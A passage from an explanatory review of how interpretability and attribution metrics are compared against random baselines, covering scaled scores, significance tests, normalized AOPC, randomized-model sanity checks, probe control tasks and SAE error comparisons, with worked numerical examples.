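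The gap to random explanations doesn't have to change the order either. Subtracting the same number from every score leaves the order intact, so the tau of 0.50 must come from drawing a new random explanation for each candidate. An evaluator who uses one random explanation for all the candidates ($K=1$) preserves the order. Part of QGE's measured advantage therefore comes from a problem that is easy to avoid. But reusing a draw doesn't make it a good estimate of the average, so QGE may still be better at separating above-average explanations from below-average ones.

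Relative scores become useful when someone pools results across inputs or models, for example to find the predictions in a batch that most need a better explanation. The brute-force tests do not cover this use, because they compare rankings only within one input. Eiras-Franco and colleagues report that the QGE values of all possible rankings centre on zero and take this as support for their first requirement, but the same would be true for any metric, because every ranking is the reverse of another and the gaps between their scores cancel in pairs. A positive QGE means that a ranking scores higher than its reverse, but not necessarily higher than the average.

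QGE is a gap, not a percentile. Like the gap to the average, it scores the flawed ranking of toy model A (1.33) higher than the perfect ranking of B (0.67). Anyone who used QGE to decide which explanation to improve would pick B's, which is already perfect.

Basu and Chakraborty report a measure that partly corrects for this. They divide the gap between an explanation's score and the random explanations' scores by the standard deviation of the random scores. In the toy models, using all six rankings, this gives 0.56 for A's flawed ranking and 1.22 for B's perfect one, which restores the right order. But the measure needs enough random explanations to estimate the standard deviation, so it loses QGE's main advantage of requiring little computation.

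A relative score does not correct for a poor choice of raw metric. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that different measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations of an output in opposite orders. Percentiles preserve the raw score's ranking, so two evaluators who start from different metrics can still disagree after converting to percentiles.

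### Chance as the zero point

Some researchers build the comparison with chance into the scale. Weather forecasters have long used skill scores, which show how far a forecast improves on a simple reference forecast. Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the right XAI method*, apply the same formula to attributions:

$$\text{skill} = \frac{s-s_{\text{random}}}{s_{\text{perfect}}-s_{\text{random}}}.$$

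An explanation scores 0 if it is only as good as a random one, 1 if it is perfect, and below 0 if it is worse than random. This is a scaled score that sets zero at a random explanation instead of the worst one.

Bommer and colleagues tested attribution methods on networks that predict the decade of a global temperature map. On robustness, which measures how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, every method they applied to the simpler network had a skill between 0.85 and 0.93. A random explanation is unlikely to stay the same from one input to the next, so almost any method will look stable beside it. The high scores show that the methods are far from random, but are little help in choosing between methods.

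Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, designed a metric on which random attributions score zero on average, without having to generate any. Their Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient (SaCo) sorts the pixels by attribution and splits them into equal groups, usually ten. The evaluator overwrites one group at a time, restoring the others, and records how far the model's confidence falls. The coefficient then compares every pair of groups:

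$$F = \frac{\sum_{i<j} c_{ij}\,(a_i-a_j)}{\sum_{i<j} |a_i-a_j|}.$$

Here $a_i$ is the total attribution of group $i$, with groups ordered from highest to lowest. The factor $c_{ij}$ is 1 if overwriting group $i$ lowers confidence at least as much as overwriting group $j$, and −1 otherwise. Correctly ordered pairs add to the score and wrongly ordered pairs subtract from it, with more weight for pairs whose attributions differ more. The score lies between −1 and 1. With random attributions, each pair has an even chance of being in the right order, so the terms cancel on average.

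Wu and colleagues compared SaCo with four older metrics on ten attribution methods and three image datasets. On the older metrics, random heat maps sometimes outscored published methods. One reason is that those metrics delete pixels cumulatively. In a photograph of a linnet, the model had lost over 0.9 of its confidence after 30 per cent of the pixels were deleted, whether the ranking came from a real method or was random, and deleting the rest lowered its confidence very little further. On SaCo, the random maps scored close to zero and most of the real methods scored higher.

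Although zero is fixed, scores and rankings can still change with the number of groups. When Wu and colleagues raised that number from five to 20, a method called ATTCAT moved from sixth place to second, and Conservative LRP fell from 0.05, slightly better than chance, to −0.02, slightly worse. Zero is also only the average for random maps. A random map can score above it on a particular image by luck, so a small positive SaCo on one image proves little.

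### Testing the difference from chance

An explanation can beat random ones by luck, so many researchers add a significance test. A catalogue of explanation metrics by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, calls this a common strategy and lists 15 papers that use it. In *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020) go further and test whether replacing each feature with a random but plausible value would leave the model's output much the same.

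A well-known example is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. It measures whether a network uses a human concept, such as stripes, to recognise a class, such as zebras. The researcher trains a linear classifier on one layer's activations to distinguish pictures of striped things from random pictures. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary represents "striped". The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which a small step in that direction raises the network's output for "zebra".

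A meaningless set of pictures also produces a direction, and therefore a score. Kim and colleagues guard against this by repeating the training, typically 500 times, with different random pictures each time. They use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value they expect by chance. Later practice compares the scores more directly. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) trains further directions on only random pictures and tests whether their average score equals that of the real concept. The random average is often very close to 0.5, which supports Kim and colleagues' choice of that value.

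Repetition matters because the result can shift between runs depending on the random pictures chosen, as *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) notes. But many repetitions also make it easy for small differences to reach significance. If the scores had a standard deviation of 0.10, the average of 500 independent runs would have a standard error of about 0.0045, and an average of 0.52 would easily pass the test. The score would differ reliably from 0.5, but the concept would still have very little effect on the network's output. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) also objects that the t-test underestimates how much random directions vary. It proposes shuffling the labels of the concept pictures and comparing the real score with the shuffled ones. This method produced no false positives on the concepts in its experiments.

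A method's attributions can be significantly better than random on average without each one being better than random. In *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, Kechyn (2026) tested attributions for a network that forecasts grocery sales, using 30 product histories. Hiding the inputs in order of attribution changed the forecast faster than hiding them in random order, with an average gap of 0.217 ($p<0.001$). Revealing them in order of attribution also beat random order, by an average of 0.271 ($p<0.01$). But the gaps varied widely across products, with standard deviations of 0.24 and 0.44. If they followed a bell curve, random order would have matched or beaten the attributions for about 18 per cent of products on the first test and 27 per cent on the second. Kechyn therefore claims that the method is faithful across products, not for every forecast. A shop manager who wants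 to rely on one explanation would need to compare it with random order for that forecast.

Relative tests can also support explanations that a fixed standard would reject. Integrated Gradients should satisfy completeness, meaning that the attributions should add up to the difference between the model's output on the real input and on the reference input. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) found that the sum was typically off by about half of that difference or more on a language model that routes each word through a few of its many subnetworks. Yet deleting input words in order of attribution did better than deleting them in random orders for 91 per cent of the generated words, and inserting them in order of attribution did better than random insertion for 78 per cent. The size of the error in the sum correlated only weakly with the gap over random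 order (−0.26 and −0.22).

Nguyen overstates the result in concluding that judging these attributions by completeness would throw out rankings that the faithfulness test shows to be correct. The test compared the rankings with only five random orders, and a ranking can beat those while getting much wrong. One might also expect the weak correlation, because completeness concerns the size of the attributions and deletion uses only their order. Readers can reasonably use these rankings to find which words mattered most, but they cannot trust the numbers to show how much each word contributed.

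## The case for scaling scores between the worst and best possible

Beating random explanations does not show how close an explanation comes to the best possible score. Suppose an explanation scores 0.25 and random ones average 0.10. The 0.25 is nearly perfect if no explanation could score above 0.30, but poor if the best could reach 0.80. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2025) found that the highest possible score averaged about 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another, although both classified the same short Yelp reviews. The paper concludes that a score is hard to interpret without knowing the lowest and highest values it could have taken.

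### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

AOPC (area over the perturbation curve) is the average fall in output that Samek and colleagues used to score deletion. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, has two versions of it. Comprehensiveness is how far the model's confidence in its prediction falls when the evaluator deletes the top-ranked words, so a large fall is good. Sufficiency is how far it falls when the evaluator keeps only those words, so a small fall is good.

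Edin and colleagues compute comprehensiveness and sufficiency by deleting every feature in turn and averaging the falls in the model's output, as in the toy models in the first section. They delete from the highest attribution down for comprehensiveness and from the lowest up for sufficiency. Sufficiency is therefore the comprehensiveness of the reversed ranking, so the best possible sufficiency is also the worst possible comprehensiveness. For the same reason, comprehensiveness minus sufficiency is the Quality Gap Estimate of Eiras-Franco and colleagues.

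Researchers compute these metrics on different scales. *ERASER* measures the fall in probability after deleting the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) measures the fall in log-probability, which has no upper limit, after masking one to five words, or 1 to 5 per cent of a longer text. *DocXEval* (2026) computes AOPC for descending, ascending and random orders. The random order gives the chance score, but the three orders do not establish the highest and lowest possible scores.

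### Why models have different limits

Edin and colleagues built four small models to show what determines the lowest and highest AOPC that any ranking of the features can reach. Each model takes four features and outputs 1 when all are present and 0 when all are missing. The table gives both limits for each model, along with the average AOPC over all rankings.

| Model | Formula | Lowest | Average | Highest |
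|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | $0.2x_1+0.3x_2+0.1x_3+0.4x_4$ | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| $f_2$ | $0.1x_2+0.7x_3+0.2x_4$ | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| $f_3$ | $0.7(x_1 \text{ or } x_2)+0.3(x_3 \text{ or } x_4)$ | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| $f_4$ | $0.7(x_1 \text{ and } x_2)+0.3(x_3 \text{ and } x_4)$ | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.93 |

The first two models differ in the same way as toy models A and B in the first section. $f_2$ depends mostly on one feature, so its output falls sooner and its best ranking scores higher than the best ranking for $f_1$.

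Interactions between features also affect scores. In $f_3$ either feature of a pair is enough, so deleting one changes nothing, whereas in $f_4$ both are necessary, so deleting one removes everything the pair contributed. Even the worst ranking for $f_4$ outscores the best ranking for $f_3$.

How much a heat map beats a random ordering also depends on the input. Samek and colleagues found a much smaller margin on photographs of cluttered scenes than on photographs of objects, and they attributed this to cluttered scenes having evidence almost everywhere.

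In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) had already tried a kind of scaling that takes less compute, since it needs only one extra run of the model. It divides comprehensiveness by the fall in confidence when the evaluator deletes the whole text, and they applied a similar correction to sufficiency. One of their models, which looked for personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, predicted "no attack" even for an empty text. An explanation of that prediction could therefore look perfectly sufficient without containing a single word, and the correction exposed this. It would not help with the four small models, whose scores would stay the same because their outputs all fall from 1 to 0 when every feature is missing.

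### Normalized AOPC

Edin and colleagues instead search for the actual limits of each model on each input, and use them as the worst and best values in the scaled-score formula from the first section. The correct rankings of $f_1$ and $f_2$ now both have a comprehensiveness of 1 and a sufficiency of 0, the best value for each. (Researchers who study circuits use a similar scale, with the whole model as the ceiling.)

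The exact version scores every possible order of the features. Edin and colleagues used it on texts of up to 12 features, which have up to 479 million orders. The model's output depends only on which features are missing, so an evaluator who stored the results would need 4,096 runs of the model for 12 features. Each added feature doubles that number.

For longer texts, they use beam search, adapting a method from *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022). To look for the highest possible score, the program tries each feature as the first deletion and keeps the $B$ deletions that reduce the output most. It extends each of these with every remaining feature in turn, adds the new fall in output to the running total, and keeps the $B$ sequences with the largest totals. It repeats this step until the sequences include every feature. A second search looks for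 the lowest possible score by keeping the smallest totals instead.

For a text with $N$ features, this takes about $BN^2$ runs of the model, compared with $N$ for the raw score. With $B=5$ and BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, a text of a hundred features took about a minute on a powerful graphics processor, and a text of 512 tokens took about ten minutes. The limits do not depend on the explanation, so the evaluator can reuse them for every attribution method.

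Edin and colleagues choose the beam size $B$ by doubling it until the limits stop changing. Five was enough for most of their datasets, but a set of news articles needed 1,000, and so 200 times as many runs. They suspect that the news models combine words in such a way that the output falls only after several are deleted. A small beam would discard such combinations early, because the first deletions seem to have no effect.

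A beam that is too small always makes the estimated range too narrow. Every order it finds is a valid order, so the true ceiling is at least as high as the estimate and the true floor is at least as low. An explanation could therefore score above 1. On the short texts, however, beam search with $B=5$ ranked models and methods almost exactly as the exact version did.

### How scaling changed the rankings

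The experiments covered twelve language models, eight attribution methods and five text datasets. One method, DecompX, follows contributions through every layer of a network. On short Yelp reviews, its raw comprehensiveness was 0.51 for one model and 0.61 for another. After scaling, the scores were 0.84 and 0.69, which reversed the order of the two models.

On longer texts, Edin and colleagues compared the raw and scaled rankings using Kendall's tau. For comprehensiveness, tau for model rankings was between 0.71 and 0.93 on four datasets, but only 0.25 on the news articles, where about 62 per cent of pairs of models kept their order. For sufficiency, it ranged from 0.43 to 1.00. Rankings of attribution methods within a model changed less, with tau between 0.81 and 0.99.

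Edin and colleagues conclude that scaling is unnecessary for comparing methods on one model and one dataset, though they add that they tested too few cases to be sure. Their figures show some changes in how the methods rank. Scaling preserves the order of explanations for a single input, but it can change the order of methods' averages over several inputs. Suppose scores can range from 0 to 1 on one input and from 0.10 to 0.20 on another. Method X scores 0.80 on the first and 0.10 on the second, while method Y scores 0.75 and 0.14. X has the higher raw average, 0.450 against 0.445, but Y has the higher scaled average, 0.575 against 0.40.

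The results matter most for studies that compare models. Edin and colleagues found eleven papers at leading conferences that compare AOPC across models, and they call for a re-evaluation. Several of these papers propose ways to make models easier to explain. The problem also matters for newer work such as *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), which uses comprehensiveness and sufficiency to study how removing attention layers from a language model affects explanations. Removing layers may change the range of attainable scores as well as the quality of the explanations.

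Some differences between models remain after scaling. On longer Yelp reviews, DecompX's raw comprehensiveness was 0.63 for a BERT model and 0.29 for a RoBERTa model, both trained on film reviews. The scaled scores were 0.75 and 0.44, so the models' different worst and best possible scores explain little of the gap. Edin and colleagues suspect that the RoBERTa model violates assumptions that most attribution methods make, for example that features act independently.

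### The reference input

The evaluator computes the floor, the ceiling and the raw score with the same reference input, so a bad reference input affects all three. In the first section, changing the reference input turned the flawed ranking of toy model A into the perfect one. Scaling would give each ranking a perfect score under its own reference input.

Picard and colleagues found that deletion's ranking of attribution methods depends heavily on the reference input. They also tested insertion, which starts from the reference input and restores the pixels in ranked order. They used 11 reference inputs, including plain colours, random noise and shuffled pixels, on 14,000 explanations of an image classifier's predictions. Insertion's rankings were much more stable across reference inputs than deletion's. But 80 per cent of insertion's score came from out-of-distribution images, meaning images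 unlike those the network had trained on, while 80 per cent of deletion's came from images closer to the training data. They measured closeness by comparing the network's activations for each image with those for the nearest training image. They argue that insertion mostly rewards methods for quickly turning a strange image into a familiar one. If so, its stability is not evidence that it measures faithfulness. Another group had proposed insertion minus deletion as a more consistent metric, but Picard and colleagues found that it also depended on the reference input.

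None of the usual reference inputs solved the problem. Those that removed more information also produced stranger images, and the classifier labelled most of the supposedly blank images as objects with high confidence. Filling the gaps with realistic generated pixels also fails, because the generator may restore the information that was removed. For example, if a classifier identifies huskies by the snow around them, the generator may fill the gap with snow again.

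Picard and colleagues propose computing a separate reference image for each network, one that brings the activations just before its final layer close to zero. These images removed more information than other reference images that made the input equally unusual. But because each network has its own reference image, it is harder to make the comparisons between models that scaling is meant to allow.

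### Training the network to cope with missing features

ROAR, the retraining test of Hooker and colleagues, handles the strange images that deletion produces by training new networks on them. It needs new networks for each attribution method, and the shape of the deleted region can itself reveal the class. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2025) instead fine-tunes one copy of the original network on inputs with randomly chosen features missing, up to 10 per cent of the input, so the gaps contain no information about any explanation.

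One way to score an explanation is to delete a random half of its top $s$ features, but never more than 10 per cent of the whole input. If an image has 1,000 pixels and the explanation selects 300, half would be 150, so the limit of 100 applies. The score measures how far accuracy falls over 50 random draws. A second score, which should be low, measures the fall when features outside the explanation are deleted in the same way.

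They tested the metric on explanations whose correct order they knew. They took a heat map from an established method and mixed in more and more noise, which should make it steadily worse. A correlation of 1 means that a metric ranks the maps correctly, and −1 means that it ranks them backwards. These are the results for deleting important pixels from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs:

| Metric | SmoothGrad Squared maps | GradCAM maps |
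|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 0.68 | −0.81 |
| ROAR | 0.66 | −0.99 |
| Random partial deletion, no fine-tuning | 1.00 | −0.20 |
| F-Fidelity | 1.00 | 0.60 |

With the GradCAM maps, ordinary deletion and ROAR scored the noisier explanations higher. F-Fidelity did much better but still produced errors. With the other maps, deleting only a random part of the explanation was enough, and fine-tuning brought no further improvement.

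On text, ordinary deletion already ranked the explanations almost perfectly, so Zheng and colleagues recommend the simpler metrics there. Text models also lost less accuracy when features were missing. With 10 per cent of the input missing, one image classifier's accuracy fell from 73 to 42 per cent, but stayed at 73 with fine-tuning. A text classifier's accuracy fell only from 82 to 80 per cent without fine-tuning. This is somewhat reassuring for normalized AOPC, which Edin and colleagues tested only on text. But detecting added noise is an easy test, and a metric that passes it could still rank two different attribution methods wrongly.

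F-Fidelity also scores explanations on a different network from the one they explain. The more features Zheng and colleagues removed during fine-tuning, the less the new network's predictions agreed with the original's. The metric reports a raw fall in accuracy, so it still doesn't define a worst or best possible score.

### What a perfect score means

The ceiling in normalized AOPC is set by the ranking that scores best on the metric, and that ranking need not be the true explanation. Zhou and Shah ask why anyone would use a different ranking if comprehensiveness really measures the quality of an explanation. On a model that classifies film reviews, their search found rankings with an average comprehensiveness of 0.740, compared with 0.682 for LIME, the best existing method they tested, and 0.218 for random rankings. The search was also slightly faster than LIME.

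Zhou and Shah found little sign that such rankings exploit quirks of the metric, since the rankings also did well on most other metrics. They then planted words that predicted randomly assigned labels. The search always ranked the planted word first when they added a single telling word to each review, but when they changed common words throughout the review, it ranked only 54 to 60 per cent of the planted words at the top. No other method exceeded 65 per cent. They explain that deleting a word that signals one class does not add a word that signals the other, so the output may hardly change. The model may also have ignored some of the planted words, because any one of them was enough to predict the label.

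The small model $f_3$ is a clearer case. Comprehensiveness is highest when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are ranked first, because the output does not fall until both are removed. Sufficiency is best when $x_1$ and $x_3$ are ranked first, because those two alone preserve the full output. No ranking is perfect on both metrics, even though the model is simple enough to understand completely. Scaling cannot settle which metric to use. It only shifts and stretches the scores for each input, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* treats metrics that differ only in this way as equivalent.

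A scaled score also does not show what score to expect by chance. From the averages in the table above, a random ranking has an expected scaled score of 0.50 for $f_1$ and $f_2$, 0.33 for $f_3$ and 0.67 for $f_4$. A score of 0.60 is therefore better than chance for $f_3$ but worse than chance for $f_4$. For the film-review model of Zhou and Shah, the expected score by chance is roughly 0.28.

Scaling can also make trivial differences look important, as it did with toy model B in the first section. In the example of methods X and Y, a difference of 0.04 on the second input became 0.40 after scaling and decided which method won. If every ranking of an input has the same score, the formula divides by zero. Researchers could avoid much of the confusion by publishing the floor, the ceiling and the average random score alongside the scaled score. Readers would then see that Y's advantage on the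 second input was 0.04 in the model's output.

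## How the choice of comparison changes the verdict

An average random score means little unless readers know whether the evaluator randomised the guesses, the explanations or the network's weights. An explanation that easily beats one random baseline may fail against another. The table lists the usual comparisons, roughly from easiest to hardest to beat.

| Comparison | What beating it rules out | What could still account for the score |
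|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | Luck | Clues in the input that any explanation could use |
| Random explanations | Any explanation of this kind would score as well | The explanation's size or smoothness |
| Random explanations of the same size and smoothness | Size or smoothness is enough | The method scores as well on an untrained network |
| The same method on a random model | Input and architecture are enough | Something much simpler works as well |
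| A good simple rival | The method adds nothing to the simple one | Both may be poor |

Even guessing has weaker and stronger forms, since always answering "no" beats random guessing on the *SAEBench* test.

Matching a random baseline to an explanation's size is usually easy. Basu and Chakraborty compared each explanation with random sets of the same number of words, and researchers who study circuits can draw random circuits of the same size. Matching smoothness takes more care, because most heat maps mark connected regions, but if every pixel gets its own random value, the top pixels will be scattered across the image. Deleting scattered pixels damages a photograph differently from cutting out one patch. A better random map would be the real map moved to a random position, or a map from another photograph.

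Size also matters when researchers train an SAE twice from different random starting points and check whether the two dictionaries agree. They pair each direction in one dictionary with the most similar direction in the other and average the similarities. Two random directions usually have a similarity close to 0, but the best match among many random directions is much higher, so *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* measures agreement against random dictionaries. On a small transformer that does arithmetic, agreement eventually reached 0.73, which was 2.44 times the random level of about 0.30. Early in training, the SAEs already reconstructed activations almost as well as they ever would, but their dictionaries agreed no more than random ones did.

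Comparison with a random model tests whether the method needs a trained network at all. SAE researchers can also randomise the SAE itself, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained SAEs with partly random ones. A simple baseline is often harder to beat than a random model because it can be designed around knowledge of the task. For example, if most photographs have their subject in the middle, a heat map that always highlights the centre may score well.

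### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found places in its brain that significantly predicted the emotional situations. The analysis tested many places separately without correcting for the number of tests. If 10,000 places contain only noise, about 500 will pass a significance threshold of 0.05.

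*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, by Méloux and colleagues, argues that interpretability has a similar problem, because its methods can produce plausible explanations of networks that have learned nothing. In one demonstration, they gave BERT random weights and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Some patterns in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive ($p<0.05$), and a simple probe predicted the sentiment better than chance.

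They point out that a correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations. Cases are harder when a score is far above chance but no higher than the same method would get on a random network. Correcting for the number of tests does not help there, because the effect is real but has nothing to do with what the network learned.

Their remedy is to run the whole method again on $B$ random models and compare the scores. For probing, this means training a new probe on each random model. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the score on the trained model and $T_b$ is the score on random model $b$, the p-value has the same form as Basu and Chakraborty's, with random models in place of random word sets:

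$$\hat p = \frac{1+\#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1} .$$

The formula works for any method that produces a score. It is called a Monte Carlo test because it estimates the distribution of chance scores by sampling.

Méloux and colleagues tried the test on three probing tasks. For the first, they took 1,000 film-review sentences, averaged BERT's activations over each sentence, and trained a linear probe on each layer to predict whether the review was positive. Every layer of the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin, but the test could not distinguish any layer from those of 20 copies of BERT with new random weights.

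Random layers scramble the input without erasing it, so their activations still depend on which words a sentence contains. A word such as "awful" is a strong clue to the sentiment, and a probe can learn to use it even if the network has never learned what the word means.

The second task was to predict each word's part of speech, using 500 sentences. Only the results for the middle layers survived the comparison with random models, and earlier researchers had also found the highest accuracy in those layers. Here too, much of the answer is in the input, since many words nearly always have the same part of speech. The important measure is therefore how far the trained model outperforms the random ones, which a comparison with random guessing can't show.

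The third task tested whether Pythia-160M, a small language model, represents geography. The researchers fed it place names and trained probes to predict latitude and longitude. They measured success by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the coordinates that a probe accounts for. Always predicting the average location would score about 0.

This time they kept the model's trained word embeddings, the vectors that represent words before the first layer, and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone had an $R^2$ of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 by the last random layer. The final layers of the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the random ones, though the researchers describe the improvement in $R^2$ as slight. The standard deviation measures only how much the random models differ from one another, so if the random models are nearly identical,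 a small improvement can equal 25 standard deviations.

They conclude that the model learns to encode space beyond what its embeddings contain. Beating the random layers is not enough to show this, because those layers made the information harder to read, lowering $R^2$ from 0.45 for the embeddings to 0.38. A trained layer with an $R^2$ of 0.42 would beat the random layers and still be worse than the embeddings. The claim therefore needs a comparison with the embeddings, which are the simple baseline in this experiment.

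### What 20 random models can show

The sentiment result is weaker than it looks. With 20 random models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer can pass the 0.05 threshold only by beating all 20. Losing to one raises the p-value to 2/21, or 0.095.

Suppose a layer of the trained model is better than 98 per cent of all random models. The chance that it beats all 20 random models in a test is $0.98^{20}$, or about 67 per cent, so the test would miss this difference one time in three. With 100 random models, the layer could lose to as many as four and still pass, so it would pass about 95 per cent of the time.

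Correcting for the number of layers increases the number of random models needed. The usual correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so for BERT's 12 layers it becomes 0.05/12, or 0.0042. Reaching a p-value that low takes at least 239 random models. The 100 models in the geography experiment would not be enough either, because their smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or 0.0099.

No layer could have passed a corrected test with 20 random models, so the middle layers that passed on parts of speech must have done so without the correction. If the 12 layers were independent and no better than random, the chance that at least one would pass by luck is about 44 per cent. This is the salmon problem on a smaller scale. Agreement with earlier research makes the result more credible, but the p-values alone don't establish it.

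Méloux and colleagues defend using few random models by arguing that the test is valid for any number $B$ of them. The formula does keep the false positive rate at or below the chosen threshold for each test, but a test with few random models can still miss a real difference. For sentiment, the trained model's advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers, so the nonsignificant result is only weak evidence that there was no difference.

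The evaluator can also correct for the number of layers using fewer random models, by comparing the best layer of the trained model with the best layer of each random model. This requires only one test, so 20 random models are enough to pass at 0.05, but the result does not show which layers learned something.

The researchers call passing "a low bar", even with enough random models. It rules out one bad reason for a high score but does not show which explanation is correct. The researchers illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input, 0 or 1, into two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. A alone, B alone or both together could explain the output. If the evaluator disables every unit outside the explanation, all three explanations reproduce the output perfectly.

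To tell the explanations apart, the evaluator has to set individual units by hand. When the input is 0 and A is forced to 1, the network outputs 1, but the explanation that leaves out A predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 likewise refutes the explanation that leaves out B. Comparing the explanations with more random models would not have distinguished them, because the problem was what the metric measured.

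A perfect score is weaker evidence when the method is more flexible. In causal abstraction, researchers test whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm by swapping internal values between inputs and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any algorithm can be matched to any network that solves the task if the mapping between them can be arbitrarily complex. They also got perfect scores on language models with random weights when they used complex mappings. With simpler mappings, scores on a smaller network improved as training progressed.

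### Randomising the labels instead

Hewitt and Liang's control tasks keep the trained network but randomise the labels. For part-of-speech tagging, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 real ones and used it wherever the word appeared, so "run" might always be tagged as a preposition. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag.

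"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" tested probes on ELMo, an early language model. On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe had an accuracy of 97.2 per cent on real part-of-speech tags and 71.2 per cent on random ones. Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units to the probe raised its accuracy to only 97.3 per cent on the real tags, but to 92.8 per cent on the random ones. Selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, fell from 26.0 points to 4.5. A much smaller hidden layer raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags.

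*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* also compares ELMo with a network in which the layers that combine words into context are untrained, although its word vectors come from the trained model. These are the results for linear probes:

| Layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
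| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

A probe on the second layer is barely more accurate than one on the untrained network and less accurate than one on the first layer, but it is the most selective of the three. Hewitt and Liang explain that probes on the untrained network can get most tags right by recognising the words. Individual words are harder to recognise from the second layer, yet accuracy is almost the same, so its activations must carry information about parts of speech in some other form.

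This is a reasonable argument, but it shows that selectivity depends on the representation as well as the probe. The same kind of probe memorised random tags much better from the untrained network than from ELMo's second layer. The second layer's selectivity is 10.8 points higher than the untrained network's, but 10.5 of those points come from lower accuracy on the random tags and only 0.3 from higher accuracy on the real ones.

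*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a related objection, questioning the assumption that when labels are random, success on a control task must come from the probe alone. The probe it proposes works by prompting the language model, and it got 74.48 per cent of random tags right, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real tags. Judged by that gap, known as selectivity, it would have been the least selective probe in the study, although other tests suggested the opposite.

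*Understanding AI from the Inside* treats high selectivity as a sign that activations really encode the property. The untrained network's selectivity of 20.6 shows that a high score need not come from training the layer, if 20.6 counts as high. Hewitt and Liang set no threshold for high selectivity.

Different control tasks can also rule out different shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would recover the right answer when transplanted. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position in the reasoning.

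One control task assigned the same random label to every activation at a given position. A probe can learn these labels only by detecting position, so the comparison shows how much information the real probe finds beyond position. A second control shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserved the success rate at each position but broke the link between each activation and its own label. All 50 main probes beat this control, so they must have used something other than position. Their AUC, the probability of ranking a success above a failure, was higher by an average of 0.284 for one language model and 0.263 for another.

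### Random errors of the same size

A poorly matched comparison can also make an explanation look worse than it is. An SAE never reconstructs an activation perfectly. In 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions and measured how much the model's next-word predictions changed. The SAE's errors changed the predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as random errors of the same size, depending on the layer.

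This looked like a serious fault, and researchers called the errors pathological. If the errors were harmless noise, they should have done no more damage than random errors, so the SAEs seemed to be leaving out something the model needed.

But a random error is equally likely to point in any direction, while real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose activations have 1,000 dimensions but the model uses only 500 of them. On average, half of a random error's squared length falls in dimensions the model ignores, so the part that can affect the model's output is only about 71 per cent as long as the whole error. An SAE learns from real activations, so its errors may be concentrated in the dimensions that matter.

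Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the experiment with better-matched errors. They drew two artificial activations, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with the same average and the same pattern of variation as real ones, and used the direction of their difference:

$$d = \frac{x_1-x_2}{\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert} .$$

They then moved the original activation along $d$ by the length of the SAE's error. In a second version, $x_1$ and $x_2$ were real activations from elsewhere in the data.

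An earlier attempt at matching moved the original activation towards another one. Lee and Heimersheim argue that this is unfair because it subtracts part of the original activation, which has a large effect by itself. Using the difference between two other activations avoids that subtraction, and it also made the choice between real and artificial activations matter much less.

The matched errors changed GPT-2's predictions much more than the old random errors did, and generally by about as much as the SAE's errors. In the sixth layer, the two effects were nearly the same for most of the SAEs tested. Lee and Heimersheim conclude that the SAE errors are no longer pathologically large, although the match was better in some layers than others, which they could not explain.

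The same comparison weakened a result in favour of SAEs. Earlier researchers had found that pushing activations along an SAE's feature directions changes the model's output more than pushing them in random directions, which suggested that SAEs find directions the model uses. Lee and Heimersheim confirmed the finding for ordinary random directions. Compared with matched random directions, the feature directions had a larger effect for some SAEs and a smaller effect for others. SAEs that used fewer latents at a time did better.

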